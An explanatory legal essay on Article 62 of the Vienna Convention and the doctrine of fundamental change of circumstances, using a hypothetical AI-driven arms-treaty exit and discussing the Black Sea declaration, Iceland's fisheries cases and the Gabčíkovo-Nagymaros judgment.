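# Fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for leaving treaties after an AI breakthrough

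## When changed circumstances can end a treaty

Under international law, a fundamental change of circumstances may, in exceptional cases, allow a state to end or suspend a treaty that the other parties want to keep. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, sets out the conditions. Lawyers also call this ground by its older Latin name, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus").

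Suppose two rival states signed an arms treaty decades ago with no expiry date or withdrawal clause. One of them then develops AI far more capable than its rival's, and its government announces that the treaty no longer binds it because the balance of power behind the treaty has vanished. No state is known to have made this argument about AI, but governments have made it about other changes since the sixteenth century, and the rules for judging whether it is lawful already exist.

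By default, the announcing government remains bound by its treaties, because parties must perform treaties in good faith. The preamble to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) describes this rule, *pacta sunt servanda*, as universally recognized. A state that wants to leave a treaty needs an existing legal ground. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that a state may suspend a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or under the Vienna Convention. The same limit applies to ending a treaty.

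### The other ways out

The simplest exit is a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave on stated terms, usually after a notice period. The parties can also agree unanimously to end the treaty at any time, or replace it with a new one on the same subject. If the treaty has no provision on leaving, a party generally may not leave. Article 56 (official text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO 1980) makes exceptions if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice.

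Article 60 covers another ground, material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit or violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it to end or suspend the treaty. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others can end it if they all agree, while a single state that the breach specially affects can only suspend it between itself and the violator.

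The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted these articles, explained in its 1966 commentary that that would be useless for disarmament. A state that rearmed in response to another's cheating would break its promise to every other party, but if it didn't rearm, it might have no defence against the cheat's weapons. So when one party's breach radically changes the position of all the parties, any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself. Article 60 makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. It also applies only if a party has breached the treaty, and a rival does not breach a treaty merely by falling behind in AI.

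Article 61 lets a state leave a treaty that has become impossible to perform because something indispensable for carrying it out has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. The Commission had in mind a sunken island, a dried-up river or a wrecked dam. If the impossibility is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. It cannot invoke Article 61 at all if its own breach caused the impossibility. A treaty that has become unwise or dangerous to perform is still possible to perform, so Article 61 is little help to the state in the scene above.

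Governments under pressure also plead necessity. This defence belongs to the law of state responsibility, which determines what follows when a state breaks an obligation, while the law of treaties determines whether the obligation exists. Under Article 25 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the state must show that breaking its obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously damage an essential interest of the states it owed the obligation to. If it succeeds, its non-performance is not wrongful, but necessity does not end the treaty. Under Article 27, the duty to perform returns once the peril has passed, and the other states may still have a claim to compensation.

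That leaves Article 62.

### What a state must show under Article 62

The article begins with a prohibition: a state may *not* invoke a fundamental change of circumstances unless it meets the conditions. The Commission counted five, and a state needs all of them:

1. The change concerns circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.
2. It is a fundamental change.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
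4. Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent to the treaty.
5. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that the parties still have to perform.

Changes are measured from the day the treaty was concluded, so a plea has to start by describing the world as the parties then knew it. Members of the Commission agreed that general changes outside the treaty could count, but only if they affected a circumstance on which the parties' consent had rested, and the state has to name that circumstance.

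The Convention does not define "fundamental". When governments debated the draft in Vienna in 1968, the Dutch delegate complained that nobody could know for certain what "fundamental", "essential basis" or "radically" meant, and called such language dangerous in a legislative text. Schwelb (1969), in *Fundamental Change of Circumstances*, a history of the drafting written between the conference's two sessions, records the reply of Sir Humphrey Waldock, the British jurist who had led the Commission's work. Waldock quoted an English judge who had said that no combination of words could settle every controversy in advance. Schwelb granted that the critics had a point, but every legal system relies on terms like "the reasonable man", and he thought the real problem was whether anyone impartial would get to apply them. That seems right, and the Convention offers a modest answer in Articles 65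 to 68, which set out a procedure of notice and objection.

Nobody in the Commission's debate disputed that a mere change in a government's own policy is normally not enough to end a treaty. Waldock's 1963 draft expressly excluded policy changes as a ground, but the Commission split over the exclusion. Some members thought that a country that abandoned its old alignment could hardly stay in its old military alliance, and they did not want to rule that case out. The Commission eventually dropped the exclusion and trusted the other conditions to prevent abuse.

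Roberto Ago, the Italian member of the Commission, offered a useful test for the essential basis of consent. According to the United Nations record of the 1963 debate, he asked whether the parties would have concluded the treaty even in the situation that came about later. If they would have, neither can invoke the change. The test matches how the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, had dealt with France in 1932. France wanted to be free of customs-free zones around Geneva that dated from the end of the Napoleonic wars. It pointed out that industrialization and motor transport had made the zones far less important to the city's economy. But the Court found that the parties had created the zones because of Geneva's geographical position, which had not changed. The Court also agreed with Switzerland that France had waited too long to complain. It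 left open whether the doctrine was part of international law at all.

Article 62 also requires that the change radically transform the obligations still to be performed under the treaty. Earlier versions of the doctrine had considered only the change itself, and the Italian delegate in Vienna singled out this condition as the new idea in the text. On its face, the condition hurts a state whose real complaint is that the treaty has become a poor bargain. If a state has promised to keep no more than a hundred missiles, its obligation stays the same when the other side's weapons improve. The condition also can't be met once the parties have carried out the treaty in full, because no obligations remain.

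Two exclusions apply even if a state meets all five conditions. One covers any treaty that establishes a boundary. Afghanistan, Bolivia, Ecuador and Morocco wanted this exclusion deleted, and some critics argued that it would keep borders in place against the wishes of the people inside them. The Commission answered that without it the rule would become "a source of dangerous frictions". The United States tried to widen the exclusion to treaties on territorial status generally but, according to Schwelb, lost the vote 43 to 14, with 28 abstentions.

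The other exclusion bars a state from relying on a change that results from its own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation that it owes to any of the parties. Waldock had first proposed a broader exclusion, covering any change that a state's own acts had caused or substantially contributed to. Milan Bartoš, the Yugoslav member, objected with the example of a farming country that industrializes and then wants to leave trade treaties that assumed it would keep farming. It has caused the change but has done nothing illegal. The broad version was dropped, and hardly anyone in the Commission took up Pakistan's later suggestion to exclude changes that a party had deliberately brought about. A state that builds a far stronger AI without breaking any obligation therefore does not lose the plea merely because the breakthrough is its own work.

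A state that can end a treaty under Article 62 may choose to suspend it instead. Canada and Finland got this option added in Vienna by a vote of 31 to 26, with 28 abstentions. Waldock had doubts because a right to suspend might suggest that the change was not quite fundamental. The drafters replied that suspension leaves more room to renegotiate. Termination releases the parties from future performance but leaves intact the rights they have already acquired. During a suspension, the treaty continues to exist, and the parties must not do anything that would obstruct its resumption.

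### Foreseen and foreseeable

Of the five conditions, the easiest to misread is that the parties did not foresee the change. As Kolb states the modern position in an article of April 2026, the plea is excluded if the parties actually foresaw the change, which is a matter of proof, and not merely because they could have foreseen it. Kolb reasons that if they foresaw the change and wrote nothing about it into the treaty, they evidently did not think it fundamental enough to need a rule, and they cannot invoke it later. Older doctrine did consider whether a change was foreseeable. Alberico Gentili, who brought the idea into the law of nations in the sixteenth century, wrote of changes that nobody could have foreseen, and the Bavarian civil code of 1756 denied relief for changes that were easy to foresee.

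The difference is large for technology. Anyone negotiating an arms treaty in the 1990s could have predicted that computers would keep improving. Kolb's reading requires evidence, say from the negotiating record or the text, that the parties had the change in view, not just that they could have predicted it. Kolb does not say which side has to produce this evidence. That could decide cases about old treaties, since the record will often contain no evidence either way.

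A treaty's silence about a change is also weak evidence that the parties did not foresee it. Negotiators may see a change coming and leave it out because they cannot agree on what should follow. The Commission's 1963 draft would have allowed for this by barring the plea only if the parties had both foreseen the change and provided for its consequences in the treaty. By 1966 the Commission had dropped the second condition. Schwelb searched the records for a reason but found none, because the drafting committee had met in private.

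In the earlier debate, Bartoš feared that strong states would force weak ones to sign away the right to plead changed circumstances. He and Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq argued that the rule was peremptory, meaning that no treaty could exclude it. Grigory Tunkin, the Soviet member, found it inconceivable that parties could foresee a change large enough to transform their obligations. André Gros of France replied that economic treaties already provided for such changes, with set remedies for a "fundamental disturbance" in a country's economy, and that parties must use a treaty's remedy where it has one. Waldock thought it obvious that states could make their own arrangements. Schwelb agreed with Waldock that the rule was not peremptory, and sensibly distinguished specific clauses from vague ones. A clause which shows that the parties foresaw the particular change excludes Article 62, but a vague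 clause about future developments may not, and how far it reaches is an open question.

The deletion also left a drafting flaw. Read literally, the sentence bars a state from relying on an *unforeseen* change unless the change meets the conditions, but leaves the state free to rely on a foreseen one, which nobody intended. The American scholar Oliver Lissitzyn noticed the problem in 1967 and Schwelb called it easy to correct, but the wording went into the final Convention.

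### From implied clause to objective rule

For most of its history, the doctrine rested on the fiction that every treaty contains an unwritten clause under which it lasts only as long as circumstances stay the same. Writers disagreed about how far to accept this. Hugo Grotius accepted such a condition only where the existing circumstances were plainly the reason for the promise. In the eighteenth century, Cornelius van Bynkershoek called the clause a cloak for treachery, and Emer de Vattel defended it a little later.

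Rulers often behaved in ways that supported Bynkershoek's criticism. In 1741 Frederick II of Prussia signed a neutrality treaty with the town of Breslau that was to last only while the existing situation did. A few months later he declared that the situation had changed, and occupied the town. An unwritten clause was even easier to abuse, because the state that wanted to leave could decide for itself what the clause contained. Not every government behaved this way. *The Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus and the Termination of Treaties* (Garner, 1927) quotes an 1896 memorandum by US Secretary of State Richard Olney about a canal treaty with Britain that the US government had come to dislike. Olney advised the government to stop looking for ingenious ways around the treaty and ask Britain to reconsider it.

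The most famous episode began on 31 October 1870. The Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War in 1856, had neutralized the Black Sea and restricted Russia's navy there. While France and Prussia were at war and the other powers were distracted, the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, sent a circular announcing that the tsar no longer considered himself bound by these terms. In the translation that appeared in The Times' *The Treaty of 1856*, Gorchakov complained that after fifteen years the protection neutrality promised Russia was "no more than a theory". Russia had disarmed in the Black Sea, while Turkey could keep unlimited warships just outside it.

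At the conference that followed in London, Russia added that two Danubian principalities had united to form Romania and that advances in military engineering had made the Russian coast more vulnerable. The argument about Romania was weak because, as Bederman (1988) notes in *The 1871 London Declaration*, Romania had no navy. The engineering argument is more interesting because it shows that a great power was already claiming in 1871 that changes in military technology had made a treaty outdated.

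The powers answered with a declaration on 17 January 1871. Earl Granville, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Lords in a statement recorded in Hansard that the declaration affirmed an essential principle: no power can free itself from a treaty, or alter its terms, without the consent of the other parties. He also announced that a new treaty, signed that day, abolished the Black Sea clauses. Russia therefore got what it wanted despite the rebuke. One later critic called the conference a "diplomatic comedy", according to Bederman, and another spoke of a Pyrrhic victory for international law.

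I would not dismiss it so quickly.

The declaration addressed who gets to decide whether a treaty has become obsolete, without denying that time can make one so. The Council of the League of Nations repeated it almost word for word as late as April 1935, after Germany had repudiated the military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles. The declaration's weakness was that, if consent is always necessary, a state whose treaty partner refuses has no legal way out.

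The International Law Commission took that weakness seriously when it drafted the modern rule. It warned that a state stuck with an outdated and burdensome treaty might act outside the law. It thought the doctrine could serve as a "safety-valve" and help a state press the other party to negotiate. The Commission expected few cases, because most modern treaties last only a short time or let parties leave on notice. But it refused to limit the rule to perpetual treaties, because the twentieth century had shown how much can change in ten or twenty years.

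The Commission rejected the idea of an implied clause. It observed that in most cases the parties had never thought about a change of circumstances, and that pretending otherwise invited each state to read its own wishes into the treaty. So it wrote an objective rule, grounded in equity and justice, and kept the Latin name out of the text and title. It worded the rule negatively to mark the plea as an exception. Venezuela proposed a positive version in Vienna but withdrew it after strong opposition from Western and socialist states. The United States remained unpersuaded. In its 1967 comments, which Schwelb cites, it judged that the dangers of the article as drafted outweighed the value of a safety valve.

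The plea has so far been very hard to win. The Commission found that national courts before 1966 often accepted the principle but always refused to apply it to the case in front of them. According to Kolb, no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Convention entered into force in January 1980.

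## Iceland's fishing limits and the claim that technology had changed

In 1972 Iceland announced that a 1961 agreement with Britain no longer bound it. One of its reasons was that foreign trawlers had become so good at catching fish that they threatened the country's livelihood. Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, which ruled in 1973 and 1974.

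### The bargain of 1961

In 1948 Iceland's parliament, the Althing, passed a law aimed at controlling fishing on the whole continental shelf, the shallow seabed around the island. A 1901 convention between Britain and Denmark, which then ran Iceland's foreign relations, set the fishing limit at three miles. Either side could leave the convention on two years' notice. Iceland gave notice in October 1949 and was free of it in October 1951. It claimed four miles in 1952 and twelve in 1958. British trawlers kept fishing inside the twelve-mile line, and the Icelandic coastguard clashed with them and with the Royal Navy.

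The two governments settled on 11 March 1961 through an Exchange of Notes, a treaty in the form of two letters. Britain would stop objecting to the twelve-mile zone, and its boats would leave after three more years of fishing in parts of the outer six miles. Iceland said it would keep working towards control of the shelf, but would give Britain six months' notice of any extension beyond twelve miles. If the two disagreed about an extension, either could take the dispute to the ICJ.

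In *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), the International Court of Justice reviewed the records of the negotiations over the Notes and found that Iceland had first preferred arbitration. Iceland then agreed to refer disputes to the Court, but proposed wording that might have required both governments to make the request. Britain insisted on "at the request of either party" and got it in February 1961. The Notes had no expiry date and no withdrawal clause, so Iceland could not leave them as it had left the 1901 convention.

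### Iceland's plea and Britain's figures

A new Icelandic government took office in July 1971 and said it would end the agreement and extend the limit to fifty nautical miles by September 1972. It gave Britain its reasons in a note of 31 August 1971, reprinted in the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Cases, Volume I* (1975), a collection of the case papers. Iceland argued that the court clause had served its purpose because Britain had enjoyed ten years without a further extension. It also said that holding back any longer had become "excessively onerous" because highly developed fishing fleets were turning towards Icelandic waters. In February 1972 the Althing resolved that "owing to changed circumstances" the Notes no longer applied.

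The foreign ministry set out the facts in a memorandum the same month. Fish made up between 80 and 90 per cent of Iceland's exports. Foreign trawlers took about half the catch of demersal fish, species such as cod and haddock that live near the seabed. Iceland's herring fishery had already collapsed, with the catch falling from 763,000 tons in 1965 to 57,000 in 1969, and national income had dropped by some 17 per cent in 1967 and 1968. The ministry thought that the demersal stocks were now fully used and that any increase in fishing would be overfishing. It said the catching capacity of the distant-water fleets had reached "ominous proportions". Much of this was fear of what those fleets would do next, and the ministry did not say that the demersal stocks had already collapsed.

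Iceland refused to argue its case in court. In a letter dated 29 May 1972 and printed in the International Court of Justice's *Correspondence*, its foreign minister wrote that the vital interests of the Icelandic people were at stake and that Iceland would not send a representative. So the judges had to piece together its arguments from letters, speeches and resolutions.

On the facts, Britain replied that individual trawlers had become more efficient, but that the national fleets fishing off Iceland had fewer of them, which offset the gain. It added that the total demersal catch around Iceland had varied little since 1960.

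Iceland's own memorandum partly supports the first point. It lists 191 British trawlers of more than 500 tons in 1963 and only 147 in 1969, although the number above 900 tons rose from 6 to 31. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a catch can stay steady while the stock shrinks if it takes more fishing to catch the same amount. A speaker in a House of Lords debate in December 1972 said that the British fleet had fished 50 per cent more hours off Iceland in 1971 than in 1970, and that its catch per hundred hours had dropped from 67 tons in 1969 to 56 in 1971 (Hansard 1972). These figures are better evidence of crowding than of new technology, since they cover only a short period and the speaker blamed poor fishing in the Barents Sea for sending more boats to Iceland.

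### What the Court decided in 1973

In February 1973 the Court had to decide only whether Iceland still had to accept its jurisdiction, and it held by fourteen votes to one that Iceland did. The Vienna Convention was not yet in force, but the Court said that Article 62 could in many respects be considered a codification of customary international law, which binds states through general practice even if they have not signed a treaty. The Court could therefore test Iceland's plea against the article's conditions.

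Iceland first argued that the law had changed, since by 1971 many states, including Britain, claimed twelve-mile fishing zones. Iceland's prime minister told the Althing that his country would probably not have made the agreement if it had known how matters would develop. In other words, Iceland had made concessions for something it would soon have had without them. His reasoning is close to Roberto Ago's test, but applied to only one of the parties.

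The Court accepted that a change in the law can sometimes support a plea of changed circumstances, and that Iceland may well have agreed to the treaty because it wanted quick recognition of the twelve-mile zone. But a motive can belong to only one party, and the Court was looking for the essential basis of both parties' consent. It found this in the agreement's object and purpose, which was to settle the twelve-mile claim and provide a way of testing any later claim. The second purpose still applied, because Iceland had just made a later claim.

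The Court also relied on a point of fairness that is not among the conditions of Article 62. Britain had already recognized the twelve-mile zone, accepted Iceland's baselines and withdrawn its boats. The Court thought it "particularly inadmissible" for a state to take such benefits and then cancel the promise it had given in exchange. This reasoning weakens the case of any state that has already received its benefits under a treaty and wants to leave when its own obligations fall due.

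Iceland also relied on changes in fishing technology. The Court took Iceland's references to vital interests as an explanation of why Iceland regarded these changes as fundamental. That would fit what the Court called the traditional view, under which a change is fundamental if it imperils the "existence or vital development" of one of the parties. The Court never applied this test to Iceland. It noted that the two governments seriously disagreed about the facts and left them for the merits, the later stage at which it would decide the dispute over the fishing limit itself. The facts could make no difference at this stage, because even if better trawlers were about to wipe out the fish around Iceland, that would not be a reason to keep the dispute out of court.

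The Court reached the same result through the condition of radical transformation. Under that condition, the change must have increased the burden of the remaining obligations so far that performing them would be something "essentially different from that originally undertaken". Iceland's remaining obligation was to let the Court hear disputes about extensions of its fishing limit beyond twelve miles. Britain was disputing such an extension, and the Court said the obligation was still precisely what it had been in 1961.

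The word "burden" is narrower than "extent", the word in Article 62. Taken literally, it means that performance must become heavier, so a state that complained only of a poor bargain would fail.

Britain had also argued that a plea of changed circumstances never ends a treaty by itself, but gives a state the right to call for termination and, if the other side objects, to put the question to a body with power to decide it. The Court did not have to decide whether this is true in general, because the 1961 Notes already named the Court as that body. Its Statute also gives it the final decision in disputes about its own jurisdiction. Otherwise, a state could escape a court clause just by asserting that circumstances had changed, and no judge could check the assertion.

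### The fishing rights

The Court had said that changes in fishing techniques might be relevant to the merits. Iceland did not appear at the merits stage either, and the International Court of Justice did not return to Article 62 in its 1974 judgment in *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)*. It treated the 1961 Notes as valid and in force, and relied on them together with the law of the sea. It held by ten votes to four that Iceland could not enforce the fifty-mile limit against Britain, whose boats had fished those waters for centuries, or unilaterally exclude those boats.

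But the growth in fishing did help Iceland. The Court found that under customary law a coastal state that depends heavily on its fisheries has preferential rights in the waters beyond its exclusive zone. These rights apply only when fishing has become so intense that states have to limit the catch and share it out. Fishing around Iceland appeared to have reached that point. Britain itself accepted the need for a limit, because other parts of the North Atlantic now had catch limits and the boats they displaced might otherwise head for Iceland. Iceland had described much the same danger in its note of August 1971. The Court told the two governments to negotiate in good faith over a division of the fish that gave Iceland a preferential share and let Britain keep fishing there.

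More intensive fishing was irrelevant in 1973 but mattered a good deal in 1974 because the Court was applying different rules. Larger catches don't make a duty to appear in court harder to perform, but a rule about sharing fish depends on how many there are. A state that pleads a new technology, including AI, as a changed circumstance therefore has to identify the particular promise it wants to escape and show how the technology affects its performance. It isn't enough to prove that the technology is powerful or that the country is in danger.

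Iceland might have had a stronger case under a different treaty. Suppose that in 1961 it had promised to let British trawlers fish without limit between twelve and fifty miles from its coast, when each trawler could catch ten tons a day. If new trawlers could catch a hundred tons, Iceland would lose ten times as many fish to each boat under the same promise, and perhaps the whole stock. Its obligation would then be, at least arguably, "essentially different".

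Even then, Iceland would have had trouble showing that the change was unforeseen. When its government submitted the 1948 law to the Althing, it wrote that protection ought to grow "in proportion to the growing efficiency of fishing equipment", a passage the 1974 judgment quotes. So at least one party had foreseen this development thirteen years before the Notes. Iceland could have answered that it had foreseen steady improvement and not a tenfold jump. The outcome might then have depended on how precisely a state must foresee a change before it loses the plea, a question the Court did not have to decide.

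### How the dispute ended

Iceland never accepted the Court's authority over it. In August 1972 the Court ordered Iceland not to enforce the new limit against British boats while the case was pending, and told Britain to keep its annual catch to 170,000 tons. Britain complied, but Iceland began enforcing the limit soon after it took effect in September, and incidents at sea became more frequent. In November 1973, before the final judgment, the two prime ministers agreed on a two-year arrangement based on an estimated British catch of about 130,000 tons a year, compared with 207,700 tons in 1971. Both governments reserved their legal positions, so Britain did not concede that the 1961 Notes had lapsed.

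The 1974 judgment did not settle whether a fifty-mile limit was lawful in general. Judge Ignacio-Pinto, one of the four who voted against it, called the Court's answer "evasive". The majority knew that a United Nations conference was working on new rules for the sea and declined to "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". It added that both countries could benefit from any later change in the rules.

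Iceland extended its fishing limit from fifty to 200 miles in 1975, without waiting for the conference. Már Elísson, an Icelandic fisheries official, told Iceland Review at about that time that Icelanders had taken an average of 52 per cent of the demersal catch over the previous sixteen years, and that the fifty-mile limit had raised their share but not by enough. According to *The British-Icelandic Fishing Disputes, 1952-1976* (1991), Iceland acted with near impunity because the international rules on coastal waters were in turmoil.

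After another round of clashes, the two governments agreed in June 1976 to let a limited number of British trawlers fish for six more months. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea later allowed every coastal state a zone of up to 200 miles. Iceland's plea of changed circumstances had failed, but it eventually gained control of the fishery through pressure at sea, negotiation and a change in the general law.

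## The Danube dams and the narrow reading of the rule

In 1992 Hungary pleaded a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for leaving a treaty with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube jointly. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected the plea in a single paragraph (104), which opponents of such pleas still quote.

### The 1977 treaty and the halted dam

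The two countries, both then under communist rule, signed the treaty on 16 September 1977. They agreed to build two sets of dams and locks between Bratislava and Budapest and run them as "a single and indivisible operational system of works". A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would hold the river in a reservoir and send most of its water into a canal on Czechoslovak territory. A 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo, on the canal, would use the stored water during each day's peaks in electricity demand. A smaller dam and power station at Nagymaros, more than 100 kilometres downstream in Hungary, would even out the resulting surges.

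The parties would split the costs and the electricity equally. They also wanted flood control and better navigation. Articles 15, 19 and 20 required them to protect water quality, nature and fishing. They left most of the details to a joint technical plan, which they often amended. The treaty had no provision on leaving.

Work began in 1978. The parties agreed in 1983 to slow it down, and in February 1989 to speed it up by fifteen months. On 13 May 1989, the Hungarian government gave in to fierce criticism at home and suspended work at Nagymaros. It abandoned the dam there in October. One of its main fears was for the water supply of Budapest, two thirds of which came from wells along the river. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that too little was known about the environmental risks to accept them, though it could not say that the damage was certain. By then the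 Gabčíkovo dam was 85 per cent complete and the Dunakiliti dam 90 per cent, while work on the Nagymaros dam had barely started.

Communist rule ended in both countries that winter, but the new governments disagreed about the dams. Hungary's government called the project a "mistake" and proposed ending the treaty by consent. In February 1991 the Czechoslovak president called the project a "totalitarian, gigomaniac monument", but said the problem was that the Gabčíkovo power station already existed. Czechoslovakia decided to finish the project alone. Its plan, Variant C, was to dam the river on its own territory at Čunovo, about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti, and feed the canal from there.

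Construction of Variant C began in November 1991. The European Commission offered to mediate, but Czechoslovakia refused to stop building in the meantime. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May. In October Czechoslovakia closed off the river and began diverting between 80 and 90 per cent of its water, mostly for its own benefit. When Czechoslovakia split up at the start of 1993, Slovakia inherited the dispute, and that April Slovakia and Hungary agreed to take it to the Court.

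### Hungary's list and the Court's answers

Hungary defended its notice on five grounds: changed circumstances, necessity, impossibility of performance, material breach and new rules of environmental law. Necessity failed because, as the Court confirmed, it never ends a treaty. The Court had also found that the danger in 1989 was too uncertain to be a "grave and imminent peril". A distant danger can be imminent in law if it is certain to happen, but fear of a possible one isn't enough. Impossibility failed partly because Hungary's own refusal to build had originally made joint operation impossible.

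The Court applied Article 62 as customary law because both states ratified the Vienna Convention only after 1977. Hungary argued that several changes together met the article's conditions.

| What Hungary said had changed | The Court's answer in paragraph 104 |
|---|---|
| "Socialist integration", which the treaty was meant to serve, had ended | Politics was relevant in 1977, but not so closely linked to the treaty's object and purpose that it was an essential basis of consent |
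| Both countries had become market economies | The same |
| The project had become less profitable | The record did not show that profits were bound to fall far enough to transform the obligations radically |
| Environmental knowledge and environmental law had advanced | These developments were not "completely unforeseen", and Articles 15, 19 and 20 let the parties take account of them |
| Czechoslovakia had replaced the joint system with its own scheme, and treated a flexible framework as an "immutable norm" | No separate answer |

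The first answer depends on how the Court identified the treaty's purpose. As in Iceland's case, it looked at what the parties had set out to do, which here was to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation. A dam can do all of that under any system of government. This method disadvantages a state whose political motives were real but barely appear in the treaty's terms. Hungary might have done better if the Court had asked, as Roberto Ago's test requires, whether the parties would have concluded the treaty in the later situation. By 1991 neither government had much good to say about the project, and the Czechoslovak environment minister called it "old" and "obsolete".

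Its reasoning also doesn't apply to treaties whose purpose is political. In a military alliance against a third state, the parties' political alignment is hard to separate from the object of the treaty. Some members of the International Law Commission had refused to rule out that case in 1963.

The Court was less strict about profitability than people sometimes assume. It said that the evidence did not show a large enough fall, which implies that a complete collapse might have been enough. In 1973 it had asked whether the remaining obligation had become a heavier burden. A dam costs the same to build whatever its electricity sells for, so the Court may have slightly loosened its own test by considering profitability, though it did not say so. A state making this argument would need figures showing how far profitability had fallen.

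### "Completely unforeseen"

The answer on environmental knowledge has caused the most argument, largely because of the word "completely", which does not appear in Article 62. Morgandi and Bartels (2023), in *Exiting the Energy Charter Treaty under the law of treaties*, object that the word creates a test almost nobody can pass. They argue that an event can be unforeseen even if the parties gave it a small chance of happening, but it is *completely* unforeseen only if they gave it no chance. By that standard, they say, even a visit from flying saucers would not qualify, since the FBI gives it a probability above zero.

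They are more sympathetic to a few other writers' test, which requires the change to have been possible but improbable when the parties signed. They also cite a 1957 draft by Gerald Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor in the Commission's work on treaties, which referred to what the parties might have anticipated through "reasonable foresight". The draft is awkward support for their position because it would have excluded foreseeable changes as well as foreseen ones. Kolb reads the final text as excluding only changes the parties actually foresaw.

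Morgandi and Bartels are right that the word has no basis in the article, but they probably make too much of it. A few lines later, the Court restated the requirement and said simply that the change must have been "unforeseen". The two governments had also written duties to protect water and nature into their 1977 treaty, so they evidently had environmental problems in view, even if they did not know what scientists would know by 1992. The most natural reading is that the parties had foreseen this kind of change but not its details.

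Iceland's case left open how precisely parties must have foreseen a change to lose the right to invoke it. The Danube judgment suggests that a general awareness may be enough, which would make it harder for a state to leave a treaty on this ground.

### Clauses that let a treaty adapt

The Court also relied on Articles 15, 19 and 20, which it said were "designed to accommodate change". They required the parties to protect the river and to keep agreeing on how to do it, but set no fixed standards, so the parties could add new scientific findings and legal standards to the joint plan without changing the treaty. The Court concluded that the treaty was "not static".

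A clause that provides for a kind of change weakens a plea under Article 62 in two ways, although the Court did not separate them. The clause is good evidence that the parties expected changes of that kind. It also allows the obligations to be adjusted as events change, which makes it difficult for a state to show that events have radically transformed them.

The weakness is that both parties must agree to any adjustment. Hungary wanted work to stop before any environmental study, because it thought continued building would prejudice the result. Czechoslovakia was willing to study the problem but not to stop work. The Court declined to blame the deadlock on one side alone, yet it counted the adaptation clauses against Hungary even though they had produced no agreement in three years.

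The argument also does not cover every change, because the clauses about water, nature and fish had nothing to do with the end of socialism or the price of electricity. For those changes, the Court had to rely on its other reasons.

### Why the plea is exceptional

At the end of paragraph 104, the Court took the "negative and conditional wording" of Article 62 (*may not*, *unless*) as a clear sign that the stability of treaties requires that the plea succeed only in exceptional cases.

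A positive rule could have contained the same conditions, but the negative wording means that the treaty stands in case of doubt. A state that wants to leave must satisfy every condition, so a gap in the evidence counts against that state, as it did against Hungary on profitability.

A rule can be exceptional simply because few situations meet its ordinary terms, so calling it exceptional does not mean judges should read each condition as strictly as possible. The Court did not discuss the difference between a rule that rarely applies and one that is read strictly. Critics of "completely unforeseen" are in effect objecting that the Court made an already narrow rule narrower.

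### Premature notice and Hungary's own fault

Hungary's argument from material breach failed because it gave notice of termination too early, in May 1992. The Court held that Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty until it closed the river that October. It treated the earlier construction of Variant C as preparation, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the project.

The Court also noted that Hungary gave six days' notice of termination. Both parties accepted that the Vienna Convention's rules on notice and objection generally reflect customary law. The Court set no minimum period and said, quoting one of its earlier opinions, that states should settle the length of notice by consulting and negotiating in good faith. But Hungary had suffered no injury from Czechoslovakia's acts either when it gave notice or when the treaty was supposed to end, so its termination was premature.

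Hungary's termination would probably have failed even if it had waited until November. In paragraph 110 the Court found that Czechoslovakia had diverted the river as a result of Hungary's earlier wrongful conduct, and that Hungary had therefore "prejudiced its right to terminate" the treaty. This passage concerns breach, but Article 62 separately bars a state from invoking a change that its own breach brought about. The Court did not need to apply that bar, but it could have used it against Hungary's complaint that a unilateral scheme had replaced the joint one, because Hungary had stopped building first.

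### A treaty that neither side was performing

The Court held by fourteen votes to one that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and then abandon its share of the works. It held by ten to five that Czechoslovakia had not been entitled to put Variant C into operation, and by eleven to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty.

The Court rejected Hungary's argument that a two-party treaty cannot survive when both parties have repudiated it. The parties had carried out much of this treaty over many years and at great cost, and the Court thought that letting one of them cancel it because both had broken it would set a dangerous precedent. They could end it by agreement at any time, but Czechoslovakia had always objected.

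The Court was far more flexible about what Hungary and Slovakia should do next. It did not order Hungary to build Nagymaros. Both sides had effectively given up the plan to generate electricity mainly at peak hours, so there was "no longer any point" in a dam meant to even out the resulting surges of water. The Court told the two countries to negotiate in good faith, apply current environmental standards to the existing power station, and run the works jointly unless they agreed otherwise. Each owed the other compensation, and the Court suggested that they cancel their claims.

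Hungary lost on Article 62 but did not have to build the dam it had abandoned. The changes since 1977 were not enough to end the treaty, but the Court considered them when deciding what good-faith performance required twenty years later. A government that mainly wants relief from one outdated obligation may therefore have more success arguing about how to perform the treaty than declaring it over.

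### Is the reading too strict?

In *The 25th Anniversary of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case*, Binder (2022) argues that the ordinary grounds for ending treaties are badly suited to environmental danger, because the harm usually lies in the future and the science is uncertain, while the law requires a change that is already clear. Binder counts only one case in which an international court accepted a plea under Article 62, a 1998 case about Yugoslavia that Kolb's count leaves out.

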